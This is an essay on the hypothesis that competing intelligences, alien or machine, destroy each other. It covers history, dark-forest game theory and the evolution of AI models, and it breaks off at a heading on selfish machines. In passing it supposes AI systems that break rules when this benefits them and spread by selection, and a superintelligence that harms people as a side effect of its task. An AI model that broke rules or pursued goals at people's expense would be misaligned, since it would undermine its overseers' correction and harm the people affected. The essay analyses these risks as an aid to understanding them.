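# Hostile aliens, hostile machines and the argument that rival forms of life destroy each other

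## The argument and where it came from

Several scientists, philosophers and novelists have argued that when two kinds of intelligent life compete, one may destroy the other. The two sides might be humans and aliens, or living beings and machines. In most versions, the destroyer need not be cruel. It might need the same materials as its rival, fear it or ignore it. If humanity loses, the outcome is extinction or something close to it, so the argument belongs to the study of existential risk.

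An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, in *Existential Risks* (2002), refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than humanity. The difference matters if machines built on Earth kill everyone and carry on by themselves, because intelligence that began on Earth would then survive without humanity. Bostrom also used "risk" in a subjective sense. He counted the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk because some people worried at the time that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it could not have. An alien attack can therefore qualify as an existential risk before anyone has shown that it is likely, or even feasible.

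### The four premises

1. Resources are limited, so kinds of life with overlapping needs compete for them.
2. Natural selection favours the kinds that take more.
3. Nobody can verify a stranger's intentions, so fear alone may prompt an attack.
4. One side can become able to destroy the other.

The conclusion is that coexistence may end in destruction.

At its extreme, competition over resources leads to what ecologists call competitive exclusion, in which two species depend on the same limited resource in the same way and one of them disappears. Species that eat different things, or the same thing in different places, can share a territory for a very long time, so the argument's premise applies only as far as the two parties' needs overlap. A biological alien might need a warm planet with liquid water, as humans do, but a machine that runs on sunlight and metal might have no use for such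 a planet, or might use it as raw material.

Natural selection makes inherited traits more common when they raise survival and reproduction. Writers who apply it to civilizations expect it to favour the ones that spread. The astronomer Carl Sagan was more hopeful, and thought that aggressive species would wipe themselves out with their own weapons and leave the galaxy to peaceful ones with little urge to expand. The astrophysicist and novelist David Brin replies in *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* that rabbits are unaggressive but still expand, and that the descendants of the few who settle one new world will be the ones who go on to settle the next. This answers Sagan, but it doesn't show that expanding civilizations would be hostile to the inhabitants they meet, which the argument also needs. It also assumes that the urge to expand passes from parent to offspring, which is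 clear for rabbits but much less clear for a civilization that can change its policy by a vote. An expansionist civilization is one that spreads from star to star and visibly changes what it occupies. The economist Robin Hanson calls such civilizations "grabby".

Fear can cause conflict even without scarcity or selection. A pre-emptive strike is an attack meant to prevent one that the attacker fears. In a Hobbesian trap, named after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, two parties who would both prefer peace attack because each fears the other will attack first. Two civilizations with more energy than they could ever use might still fall into this trap. The dark forest argument applies the same reasoning to civilizations in space, and holds that those that cannot verify each other's intentions should hide and destroy any others they find.

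A rival that competes, multiplies and is afraid can destroy the other side only if it can also reach and overpower it. The premise is about what one side can *become* able to do, because the balance of power may shift. A neighbour that is harmless today may be dangerous after ten or a thousand years of technical progress.

The premises support the conclusion through two separate arguments. One combines competition and selection with the power to destroy, and the other combines unverifiable intentions with the power to destroy. Showing that resources in space are plentiful would weaken only the first argument, but showing that neither side could ever destroy the other would defeat both. The conclusion is also modest, since the word "may" means that one possible path is enough to support it. The serious disagreement is over how probable each premise is for a given pair of rivals.

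### Three kinds of rival and three reasons for harm

Extraterrestrial intelligence (ETI) is any intelligent being or system, biological or machine, that did not originate on Earth. A machine intelligence is an artificial system able to pursue goals, whoever built it. The two classes overlap, and writers have applied the argument to biological aliens, machines built by aliens, and machines built by people. Artificial life is a third class, covering anything made rather than born in nature that copies or maintains itself, whether in software, hardware or living cells. A computer virus fits that definition, although it is not intelligent. Natural selection acts only on things that reproduce with variation, and an intelligent machine need not copy itself, so the premise about selection does not automatically apply to every intelligent machine.

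The premises fit some of the three cases better than others. Aliens of either sort start out light-years away, which makes an attack difficult and their intentions very hard to learn. Machines built by people start out on the same planet as people and use the same electricity and land, so distance protects neither side. But their builders can examine them, test them and choose what to build next, which no one can do with aliens.

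The reasons for harm differ too. Hostility means destruction is the goal. The standard example is the berserker, a war machine in the stories of the American writer Fred Saberhagen. Its builders made it to exterminate an enemy species, but it then exterminated the builders and any other life it could find.

Fear can lead parties to fight even when all they want from each other is safety. Bostrom repeats an example from the literature on molecular nanotechnology, the still hypothetical construction of microscopic machines that copy themselves. Two states of roughly equal power acquire the technology and begin to arm. In a crisis, each is better off striking first whatever the other does, and the war that follows could destroy both of them and everyone else.

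An indifferent machine or alien civilization can harm people as a side effect of pursuing another goal. In Bostrom's example, people tell a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human mind, to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked the question in the process. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) includes a similar idea about aliens from the astronomer David Kipping, who muses that another civilization's probes might simply convert planets into computing material.

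Proof of good intentions would calm a frightened neighbour, but it would not stop a berserker or affect a machine doing arithmetic. A builder's intentions also don't determine what the machine's descendants will do. As Centauri Dreams describes, a civilization could send out self-copying probes purely as scouts, and over aeons errors in copying their programs could produce destructive offspring that also reproduce. These offspring would behave like berserkers even though nobody had intended any harm.

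### History of the idea

The suggestion that machines might displace people goes back at least to 1863. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, obtained Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived there and published an anonymous dialogue about it in late 1862. He followed it on 13 June 1863 with *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press under the pseudonym Cellarius.

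In Butler's account, usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. He expected machines to overtake their makers, but not to kill them. People would become to machines what the horse and the dog are to people, and would probably be better off for it, because machines would need humans to feed them, repair them and build their young. Butler allowed that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, which he thought was very remote. His argument is an early objection to the premise about competition, since rivals that need each other have a reason not to destroy each other, but it applies only while machines depend on people.

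Butler argued that the machines would be kind, but he still called for "war to the death" against every one of them. The only extermination in the letter is therefore the one he urges humans to carry out, against a rival that has so far served them, for fear of what it will become. He added that if such a war was already impossible, this proved that human servitude had begun. Butler reworked the material as the "Book of the Machines" in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and Darwin took offence, according to Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*.

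Malevolent visitors from space had appeared in satire early in the nineteenth century, but H. G. Wells gave the alien case its lasting form in *War of the Worlds* (1898). His Martians have "intellects vast and cool and unsympathetic", and they invade because Mars is cooling and a warmer planet nearby holds only what they regard as inferior animals, not out of malice. The opening chapter, in the Standard Ebooks text, describes life as an incessant struggle for existence and likens the Martians to humans, whose own conquests claimed the bison, the dodo and the people of Tasmania as victims. Wells was wrong that the Tasmanians had entirely vanished, since Aboriginal Tasmanians have living descendants, but the passage introduced the analogy with colonial invasion that later writers would use. He had already treated the general theme without aliens in an 1894 essay, *The Extinction Of Man*, which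 attributed humanity's disbelief in its own extinction to egotism and pointed to earlier animals that had dominated land or sea and then died out.

Saberhagen published the first berserker story in the magazine *Worlds of If* in January 1963, and the first collection in 1967. His berserkers combined Butler's self-improving lineage of machines with Wells's invaders, and relied on John von Neumann's mathematical analysis, from the late 1940s, of how a machine could build a copy of itself. A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that copies itself using material it finds on the way, so a few launches can eventually produce a great many explorers. In their 1980 paper *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, Valdes and Freitas found such probes the better choice for programmes that last more than about 10,000 years and search more than a million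 stars.

Probes of this kind made the Fermi paradox harder to explain. The paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is that we see no sign of extraterrestrial intelligence although the galaxy is old and has many planets. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that a spacefaring species could have colonized the galaxy in much less time than the Earth has existed. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) reports a calculation that even a wave of probes no faster than NASA's Voyager craft could have reached every star within 2 billion years, less than half the Earth's age of 4.5 billion years. Astronomers engaged in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) look for technosignatures, which are observable traces of technology such as radio signals or waste heat. They had been looking for five decades without a clear result when Cato Unbound's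 *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* (2014) appeared.

Brin (1983), in *The Great Silence*, brought the berserkers into this scientific debate under the name "deadly probes". He required that an explanation of the silence not depend on every alien species behaving alike, a condition he called non-exclusivity. If 99 per cent of civilizations stay at home, the other 1 per cent can still fill the galaxy, so explaining why aliens tend to stay at home is not enough. Deadly probes meet this condition because only a very small minority of species needs to build them. A lecturer's summary of the paper, *The 'Great Silence'*, supposes that one species in 10,000 is paranoid or xenophobic and that its machines destroy every other species shortly after that species discovers radio.

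In a passage reprinted in Science Frontiers' *The 'great silence'* (1984), Brin concluded that only two of the hypotheses he surveyed were wholly consistent with both the observations and non-exclusivity. These were deadly probes and "ecological holocaust", in which waves of settlers use up living worlds and move on, out of indifference rather than hostility. He found both depressing. Their consistency with silence is weak support, because an empty galaxy would be silent too. Brin did not claim that his survey showed the probes exist, and he ended by hoping that some elder species might have passed on a respect for young life.

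In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec considered a rival that humans build themselves. He expected intelligent machines to outperform and eventually succeed human beings, and he welcomed this succession, which others would call a catastrophe, because he regarded the machines as humanity's offspring. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted a war over "artilects", his word for artificial intellects of godlike ability, in *The Artilect War* (2005). He chiefly had in mind a war between people who want to build such machines and people who fear them enough to kill to prevent it, so the disaster could come before the rival form of life exists.

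The alien version gets its best-known name from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), whose characters derive a rule of hiding and killing from a few axioms about survival and scarce matter. The strategy had appeared earlier in a mailing-list exchange, *low profile*, apparently from October 1996. One participant imagined a young civilization that knows its first radio signals are spreading at the speed of light and may bring berserker probes back at nearly the same speed. The participants wanted to test the idea with a game-theoretic simulation. One remarked that if the idea was right, humanity's descendants would be the berserkers.

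Stephen Hawking brought the worry to its widest audience in 2010, when he warned against attracting the attention of aliens and compared their arrival to Columbus's in America. His warning applied to messaging (METI), or deliberately sending signals to possible extraterrestrial intelligences. Brin, himself a critic of unilateral messaging, calls Hawking's picture of plunderers from space far-fetched, but grants that predatory first contacts between human societies are precedents for parts of it.

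### The evidence for each premise

Ecology and the record of invasions on Earth are relevant to the premise about competition because they show when newcomers displace residents and when the two coexist. Physics can help answer whether an alien would need anything that humans need. Evolutionary theory and the way people copy, modify and discard AI systems are both relevant to the premise about selection. The main tools for assessing the premise about fear are game theory, which can show when a first strike would be rational, and the history of rivals who did or did not attack. Assessing the premise about the power to destroy requires physical calculation if the rival is light-years away, and tests of what AI systems can do if it is a machine built here.

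Observations of the sky bear on several premises at once. Expansionist civilizations ought to leave visible changes, whereas hidden ones would leave few or none, so the absence of visible signs is evidence against one version of the argument but reveals little about another. Expert estimates usually address the conclusion as a whole, and they are only as good as the experts' understanding of the premises. The available evidence also differs among the three rivals. Researchers can experiment on machines that people have built, but for aliens of either sort they have only theory, analogies with life on Earth, and searches that have so far found nothing.

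## Game theory: do strangers have reason to strike first?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. It applies to the premise about fear because whether a civilization should attack a stranger depends on what it expects the stranger to do. Liu's novel *The Dark Forest* gives the best-known answer, and most game theory on the subject builds on or responds to it.

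The novel starts from two axioms: survival is every civilization's primary need, and civilizations keep growing while the total matter in the universe stays constant. These give civilizations a reason to compete but not to kill a stranger on sight, so Liu adds two premises.

One argument for striking first is the chain of suspicion. A civilization that discovers another can't tell whether it is peaceful. Even a peaceful civilization might attack out of fear, because it may not know that its discoverer is peaceful too. The discoverer has to take that fear into account, the other side has to take into account that the discoverer is doing so, and so on without end. People on Earth can break such a chain by talking and by watching each other. Between stars, a single exchange of messages may take centuries, and a hostile civilization could send the same greeting as a friendly one.

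The other is the technological explosion. A civilization's technology may leap ahead in much less time than it takes to exchange messages. A weak neighbour may therefore become strong before anyone hears from it again, which gives even a very powerful civilization a reason to fear a primitive one.

A civilization that finds another therefore can't confirm that the other is harmless or count on it staying weak. Making contact would also reveal its own position. This leads to the rule of hiding and killing. The novel compares each civilization to an armed hunter in a dark forest full of others.

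This conclusion depends on the two added premises. *Dark Forest Theory* (Ou 2026), a blog essay with computer-checked proofs, lists several ways civilizations could satisfy both axioms and still live in peace. They might verify each other's intentions, or some stronger power might punish attackers. Defence might be much easier than attack. Two civilizations might also deal with each other so often that the prospect of retaliation deterred both from attacking, as it can between neighbours on Earth.

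### A game for two strangers

A small game with invented numbers shows how fear can lead to an attack that neither side wants. Two civilizations, A and B, have found each other, and each must attack or refrain without knowing the other's choice. Higher numbers are better, and the first number in each pair is A's result.

| | B refrains | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 7 |
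| **A attacks** | 7, 0 | 4, 4 |

Neither side gains from conquest here. If B refrains, A gets 10 by refraining and 7 by attacking. But if B attacks, A gets 4 by attacking and 0 by refraining.

Suppose A thinks that B will refrain with probability *p*. Refraining is then worth 10*p* to A on average, and attacking is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 3*p*. Refraining is better only if 10*p* is more than 4 + 3*p*, so *p* must be above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. A therefore does better on average by attacking even if it thinks B is slightly more likely than not to refrain.

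The game has two equilibria, or outcomes in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. In one, both sides refrain, and in the other, both attack. Both prefer peace, but attacking is risk-dominant, which in a symmetric game like this one means it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to attack or refrain. At those odds, refraining is worth 5 on average and attacking is worth 5.5.

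Small changes to the numbers can reverse this. If attacking a peaceful neighbour were worth 5 instead of 7, refraining would be the better choice whenever *p* was above 4/9, and restraint would be risk-dominant. Whether strangers should attack therefore depends on more than the structure of the game. It also depends on how much an attacker loses by launching a surprise attack and how bad it is to be caught unprepared, and nobody has measured either for civilizations.

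Ou replaces the invented payoffs with a chance of survival. Let *q* be the probability that a strike destroys its target, and suppose that a failed strike reveals the attacker, who then faces a return strike with the same chance of success. A civilization that waits dies with probability *rq*, where *r* is the chance that the other side strikes. A civilization that attacks dies only if its own strike fails and the return strike succeeds, which has probability (1 − *q*)*q*. If the cost of the weapon is negligible next to survival, attacking is safer whenever *r* is greater than 1 − *q*. The chance of being attacked must therefore exceed 10 per cent if weapons work nine times in ten, and 70 per cent if they work three times in ten.

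This calculation assumes that a successful strike also prevents the victim's own attack. That is reasonable if weapons arrive quickly, but if they take centuries, two strikes could pass each other on the way, and striking first would then protect neither side.

In the same model, suspicion does not always grow until attack is certain. Suppose 10 per cent of civilizations would strike regardless. If the rest strike out of fear with a probability equal to their fear, the estimated danger rises from 10 per cent to 19, then to 27, and eventually to 100. But Liu's premises don't imply that fear leads to attacks at that rate. If civilizations strike only when the danger exceeds 1 − *q*, and weapons work half the time, the threshold is 50 per cent, so a 10 per cent danger prompts no further strikes and the estimate stays at 10 per cent. Attack becomes certain only if the initial danger is already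 above the threshold, or if some civilizations would strike at a lower danger and thereby raise it enough for the others to strike too.

Even when mutual restraint is stable in this way, it can be the riskier choice. Ou finds that, with the same 10 per cent danger, striking is risk-dominant once weapons work more than 45 per cent of the time.

The case for hiding is stronger than the case for striking because it doesn't assume that weapons usually work or that neighbours are frightened. In Ou's model, hiding is the better choice if some civilizations are hostile, broadcasting makes detection more likely, and extinction is bad enough to outweigh the benefits of contact. A reader could therefore agree that a civilization should stay quiet without agreeing that it should destroy any others it finds.

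### First contact as a Cold War

The philosophers Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, argue that strangers in space could not understand each other, so the problem begins before either side can lie. On an influential view in the philosophy of language, words get their meaning from their use in a shared setting. Someone learning an unknown language has to see what its speakers point at, fetch and avoid. Radio signals provide no such setting, and replies would take too long to supply one. With no way to reassure each other, the two sides may fall into a Hobbesian trap, in which fear pushes both towards the risk-dominant choice. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that interstellar contact is an underestimated existential risk, and that spreading even the location of an extraterrestrial intelligence would be dangerous.

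They start from a two-player game between the United States and the Soviet Union in which war is risk-dominant, as Dam (2026) explains in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, a preprint that reviews sixteen treatments of the problem. They then extend the result to first contact with a verbal argument, not a new mathematical model. They add that the conclusion that humanity should strike first "might be premature".

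That caution is justified, because the two superpowers never fought the war that is risk-dominant in the game. They could talk, spy and retaliate, and aliens might be able to do none of these, but the example still shows that risk dominance alone is a poor predictor of what rivals will do. The argument about translation may also matter less than it seems to. Even if translation turned out to be easy, the receiver of a peaceful message would still find it hard to verify the sender's intentions.

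### Simulated civilizations

*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) uses a computer simulation to study when rational civilizations would attack out of fear. Each run has two civilizations, each with a technology level between 0 and 1 that rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. This level determines how far a civilization can see and attack. At each step, one civilization, chosen at random, can attack, hide some of the signs of its technology or do nothing. An attack destroys the other civilization if it is within reach and has a lower technology level.

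A civilization loses 1 point if it is destroyed. It may also lose points for attacking, a penalty that mainly represents moral reluctance. "Selfish" civilizations lose nothing by attacking, while "weakly universalist" ones, which attach some value to the lives of others, lose 0.1 points. Each civilization chooses the action it expects to serve it best over time, given uncertain observations of the other. The simplest reasoners assume the other side acts at random, and more sophisticated ones assume it is a simple reasoner with beliefs of its own.

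When attacking carried a reward, about half of all actions were attacks, because the stronger civilization attacked the weaker one on nearly every turn it had. When attacking brought neither a reward nor a penalty, about a quarter of actions were attacks. When attacking carried even a small penalty, attacks became rare.

Kuusela and Roy then modelled the technological explosion by giving a strong civilization a weaker neighbour that might overtake it. A selfish strong civilization always attacked. A weakly universalist one that expected its neighbour to act at random attacked more often when it was more certain of being overtaken. If it instead reasoned about its neighbour's motives and knew they were also weakly universalist, it never attacked, because the neighbour would gain nothing by attacking it after pulling ahead.

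In the last experiment both civilizations were weakly universalist, but each thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the other was selfish. Pre-emptive strikes returned. In the four settings where the strong civilization was surest that its neighbour would overtake it, it attacked in 14 to 23 per cent of cases. The margins of error were almost 25 percentage points either way, so the true frequency is very uncertain, although all four results point in the same direction. The weak civilization, which had almost never hidden when both sides knew each other's motives, now hid in roughly 30 to 50 per cent of cases.

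In the paper's experiments, deeper reasoning about what others think eliminated pre-emptive attacks between weakly universalist civilizations that knew each other's motives. The attacks returned only when the civilizations doubted those motives. A selfish strong civilization attacked its rising neighbour however deeply it reasoned. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's title, which suggests that thinking about what others think makes the trap worse.

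Several assumptions make attacking easier in the simulation than it would be in space. Each civilization knows where the other is. Observations and attacks are instantaneous at any distance, and a stronger attacker always destroys its target completely. The civilizations can't communicate, and there are no third parties. Kuusela and Roy chose this special case deliberately, and they say that assuming known locations is clearly invalid for the real universe. Their result shows that peaceful civilizations could attack out of fear if attacking were quick, reliable and private, but it can't show how often those conditions hold.

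In *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, Navarro and Pereau (2026) model scenes from Liu's three novels as formal games. Dam reports that in one of them, hiding is the best choice whatever the others do. Another is a volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone wants a job done but would prefer that someone else do it. Here the job is destroying a newly exposed civilization. If a civilization loses *c* by launching and gains *v* when the threat is removed, the chance that at least one civilization launches approaches 1 − *c*/*v* as the number of civilizations grows. If the loss is a tenth of the gain, that chance is 90 per cent. A large number of onlookers therefore gives an exposed civilization little protection, even though each onlooker becomes less likely to launch as the number grows. However, the game assumes that every onlooker wants the exposed civilization gone, and it leaves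 out any punishment for launching.

### Witnesses and survivors

Striking first may expose the attacker to stronger civilizations. In *The Dark Forest Rule* (2015), as Dam quotes it, Chao Yu agrees with Liu that civilizations should hide, but not that they should shoot. A civilization that discovers another can't be sure whether more advanced ones are watching. In Yu's image, a hunter who shoots a child may find other hunters looking for the shooter. Yu concludes that the safest strategy is to reduce outside contact and leave other civilizations alone.

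Philosophers have made a similar point about Hobbes's state of nature, the condition of people who live without a government. *Why Hobbes' State of Nature Is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* argues that always attacking first isn't necessarily rational there, because attackers expose themselves to their victims' violence and mark themselves as dangerous people whom others should eliminate first.

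*MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) presents a theory of interstellar deterrence. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return. Korhonen argues that a civilization so advanced that humans could never harm it would gain no security by killing them. Only a civilization that humans might one day be able to harm has a motive to attack out of fear, and it has to worry about retaliation for the same reason.

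To be safe, such an attacker has to permanently destroy its victim's ability to strike back, but its information will be badly out of date. Korhonen estimates that even if the galaxy held a million evenly spread civilizations, they would be about 200 light years apart. News of the victim would take 200 years to reach the attacker, and a weapon travelling close to the speed of light would take another 200 to arrive, so the victim would have had 400 years to develop weapons, build hidden habitats or settle elsewhere. With 100,000 civilizations, the delay would be almost 900 years. Liu's technological explosion is therefore also a risk to the attacker, because the victim may advance while the weapon is in flight.

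Survivors might recover quickly on this timescale. A population of 5,000 growing by 1 per cent a year would reach 7 billion in about 1,400 years, not the little more than 700 that Korhonen gives. That is still a short respite for an attacker who wanted permanent safety.

An attacker also faces danger from witnesses. Other species, or colonies founded by the victim or even by the attacker, might decide that a civilization that exterminates its neighbours is too dangerous to leave alone. Korhonen's argument works in both crowded and sparse galaxies. In a crowded galaxy, an attack arrives before the victim can prepare, but there are many witnesses. Greater distances between civilizations reduce the number of witnesses but give the victim centuries to prepare.

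Korhonen expresses the attacker's problem as a formula:

*P*(punished) = 1 − *P*(identified) × *P*(hit) × *P*(destroyed) × *P*(no others)

To escape punishment, an attacker must correctly identify the targets that matter, hit them hard enough, permanently end the victim's ability to retaliate, and face no other civilization that is able and willing to step in. If it is 95 per cent sure of each of these four conditions, the chance that all of them hold is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5 per cent, which leaves an 18.5 per cent chance of punishment. At 90 per cent certainty on each, the chance of punishment is about 34 per cent. Korhonen thinks these odds would at least make an attacker cautious if a single fast spacecraft could devastate its home planet.

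The formula probably overstates the danger for given values of the four factors. It assumes that any failure brings certain punishment, although survivors might not know who attacked them or might prefer to hide. It also multiplies the factors as if they were independent, but an attacker with excellent intelligence is likely to do well on several of them at once, which would raise the chance of complete success. The 95 per cent figure is a supposition, since nobody knows how confident an alien attacker would be.

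Korhonen acknowledges that deterrence works only on attackers who weigh risks and benefits, so a civilization that regarded extermination as a sacred duty might attack anyway. He also acknowledges that the argument doesn't cover accidents or carelessness. But it gives a fearful civilization another reason not to attack, because an apparently weak neighbour might be bait. An advanced civilization could imitate the signals of a primitive one to see who attacks, and then destroy the attacker.

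Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, make a different argument from unseen civilizations. If humanity found an extraterrestrial intelligence nearby, that would suggest that many more exist, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if the only other one were so close. If there are many and they haven't wiped each other out, something is probably keeping them from attacking. Each side could then assume that the other is unlikely to strike. In the illustrative game above, this would raise *p* past 4/7 and make refraining the better choice for both.

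This reply softens the earlier warning from Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, but it depends on both sides drawing the same inference. Jebari and Asker also leave open what prevents attacks, which matters because a newcomer is protected too if civilizations hold back for fear of witnesses, but not if they survive only by hiding well.

### When nobody knows who else is there

Dam quantifies how far unseen civilizations could change the decision. Dam calls a roster open when no one can know that their list of neighbours is complete. Ten of the sixteen treatments Dam reviewed assume a closed roster, in which all the players are known, as in the two-player games above.

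In Dam's model, a civilization has located a neighbour and may strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. It aims to survive for as many time steps as possible. One example makes the case for striking as strong as it could be by assuming the civilization knows that its neighbour will attack it at every step after the first. The civilization has a 90 per cent chance of surviving any step in which it is not attacked. The neighbour's attacks succeed 99 per cent of the time, and the civilization's own strikes succeed 90 per cent.

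In a three-step calculation, the civilization is there at the start of step one and has a 0.9 chance of reaching step two whatever it does. If it does nothing, the neighbour attacks during step two, and the civilization's chance of reaching step three is only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.008. Its expected number of steps is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.008, or 1.91. If it strikes, the neighbour is probably gone by step two, and the civilization's chance of reaching step three is about 0.73. Its expected number of steps is then 2.63, which is 0.72 more than if it does nothing.

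Now suppose there is also an unseen third party that destroys the neighbour before it can attack, then protects the civilization if it held its fire and attacks it if it struck. Holding fire is then better than striking by nearly 0.9 steps, and nothing the civilization has observed can rule this case out. If *w* is the probability of such a case, striking is better on average only when 0.72 × (1 − *w*) is greater than 0.9 × *w*, or when *w* is below about 0.445.

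The example assumes the worst possible third party for a striker, so striking is the better choice whenever the civilization puts the chance of any unseen party acting at 44.5 per cent or less, whatever else it believes about strangers. Above that threshold, at least one possible belief favours holding fire. Dam proves that the threshold is below one half for every course of action when strangers might be near enough to reply at once, unless the civilization knows that all its alternatives would destroy it.

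For the known aggressor, the threshold falls to 0.398 over six later steps and to 0.039 over two hundred. It falls because the benefit of striking levels off at about seven steps, while an unseen protector could in theory add up to about 179. After a strike, the civilization still has a 10 per cent chance of perishing from other causes at each step, and such a protector might remove nearly all of that danger.

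The very low figure therefore depends on the possibility of an extraordinarily powerful and generous helper. If no unseen civilization would help, the threshold over two hundred steps is 0.474. Distance also matters, because no one can reply to a strike before learning of it. If the nearest stranger's reply takes five steps to arrive, the threshold over six later steps rises from 0.398 to 0.768. But no civilization can be sure that the nearest stranger is that far away.

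The presence of unseen parties can also be a reason to strike. In one of Dam's examples, a strike reveals the striker to a weak enemy, which attacks it at once. A strong enemy would otherwise have attacked the striker, but the weak enemy's attack makes the striker slightly less likely to still be there, which is enough to make the strong enemy use its only attack elsewhere. The striker survives for an average of 4.87 of seven steps, compared with 1.97 if it had done nothing.

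Dam writes that the results "recommend no course". They include no estimate of how likely unseen civilizations are, and a probability above the threshold means only that the case for striking needs some further assumption about strangers, not that striking is wrong. Arguments for peace also need such an assumption. Liu's rule and the replies from Korhonen and Yu all rely on beliefs about who else is out there and what they would do, and game theory can't supply those beliefs.

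### Could humanity's descendants fall into the trap?

The strangers could also be human. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, argued in 2018 that if people settle other star systems, their descendants will become strangers to each other. John Danaher's *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) sets out the argument. Hobbes thought that people without a government fight for gain, safety and reputation, and that only a power strong enough to enforce peace, which he called Leviathan, can stop them. Torres argues that no such power could exist between star systems.

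Space colonies would have three reasons to strike first. Isolated colonies would face different conditions and perhaps redesign their own bodies, so they would diverge into separate species with different emotions and ways of thinking. They would be too far apart to share institutions or communicate reliably. Their weapons would also be powerful enough to make deterrence hard to maintain. Torres imagines, for example, a colony that comes to believe it should end all suffering by killing everything that can suffer.

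Torres was replying to Bostrom, who had argued that delaying space settlement wastes an enormous number of possible lives, provided that humanity avoids catastrophe. Torres concluded the opposite, that every second of delay is immensely desirable.

Countries on Earth manage without a world government, and some scholars think democracies or trading partners rarely fight each other. Torres answers that nothing guarantees distant colonies would be democracies or trade with each other. Danaher's own objection is that isolation should reduce the danger, because rivals fight over things they both want, and colonies 200 light years apart would share no resources and have little reason to think about each other.

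Danaher's objection is strong against the premise about competition but weaker against the premise about fear. In Liu's argument, a civilization that doesn't want its neighbour's resources may still worry about what the neighbour will become. But Danaher also doubts that the mere possibility of war should decide policy, and points out that people who treat every conceivable threat as urgent are the most likely to attack pre-emptively.

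The assumption of known locations in Kuusela and Roy's simulation is doubtful for aliens but would fit human colonies fairly well, since they would probably know where the others were. But colonies would also start with common languages and a common history, which would weaken the argument from translation for as long as those lasted. Korhonen expects related colonies to be the most likely witnesses to an attack, and also the closest competitors, since they need the same kinds of habitat.

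A later version of the worry relies more on probability than on fear. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that in a galaxy full of independent colonies, one would eventually release something able to destroy all the others, such as hostile self-replicating probes. Even a very small chance per colony adds up. For example, if each of 1,000 colonies had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing such a disaster, the chance of at least one within 1,000 years would be 63 per cent. JordanStone concludes that before people leave for other stars, they might need a system of government able to prevent this, and that its requirements would be extremely demanding.

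According to Korhonen, American advocates of preventive war against the Soviet Union reasoned similarly. They argued that if nuclear war had any chance of happening, it would happen eventually, so it was better to fight early. This reasoning holds only if the yearly danger doesn't fall towards zero. If the danger in the illustration halved every century, the chance of disaster would never exceed about 18 per cent, however long the colonies lasted. The danger would fall only if the colonies could improve their defences or their monitoring of each other faster than their weapons improved and their numbers grew.

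## Evolution and bargaining: would machines built on Earth compete with people?

Human colonies around other stars might diverge because nobody could watch or govern them. By contrast, the companies that build machines on Earth own the computers the machines run on, control their training, and test them before release. If natural selection turned these machines into rivals, it would have to do so despite people's efforts to make them useful and obedient.

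### Do AI models evolve?

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, they must resemble the individuals they descend from, and some variants must leave more descendants than others. None of these conditions requires genes, so they can apply to software.

Most current AI models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. A company can copy a model's weights exactly onto thousands of computers, and selection among identical copies changes nothing. Variation arises when people alter a model, for example by training it further on a particular task, attaching an adapter (a small set of extra weights), merging it with another model or giving it different standing instructions. Anyone can alter an open-weight model, whose weights are public. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* adds that every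 new model, however different, increases the variation available to selection.

Models also inherit from earlier models. An altered model keeps most of its parent's weights. Developers who train a model from scratch don't reuse weights, but they usually reuse designs, data and training methods that worked before.

Models also differ in how many descendants they leave. People run more copies of successful models and base new ones on them, while companies retire models that are obsolete or unpopular. Much other software also meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. Web browsers vary, inherit code and compete for users. Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with a browser that uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome. Browsers evolved in this sense without becoming hostile to anyone, so we can infer little about which traits will spread from the fact that Lewontin's conditions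 are met.

An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates two influences on those traits:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄

Here *z* is a trait, *w* is the number of descendants an individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The second term is the effect of differences between parents and their descendants, including any changes people make on purpose.

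For example, suppose half of a population of AI systems will break rules when they benefit from it, and users make 10 per cent more copies of these than of the others in every round. Rule-breakers would make up 72 per cent of the population after ten rounds and 99 per cent after fifty. Suppose developers also find and retrain some of the rule-breakers after each round. If they retrain 5 per cent, rule-breakers settle at 45 per cent. If they retrain 10 per cent, rule-breakers gradually disappear. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how correction can outweigh selection for a bad trait.

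### Why selection might favour selfish machines

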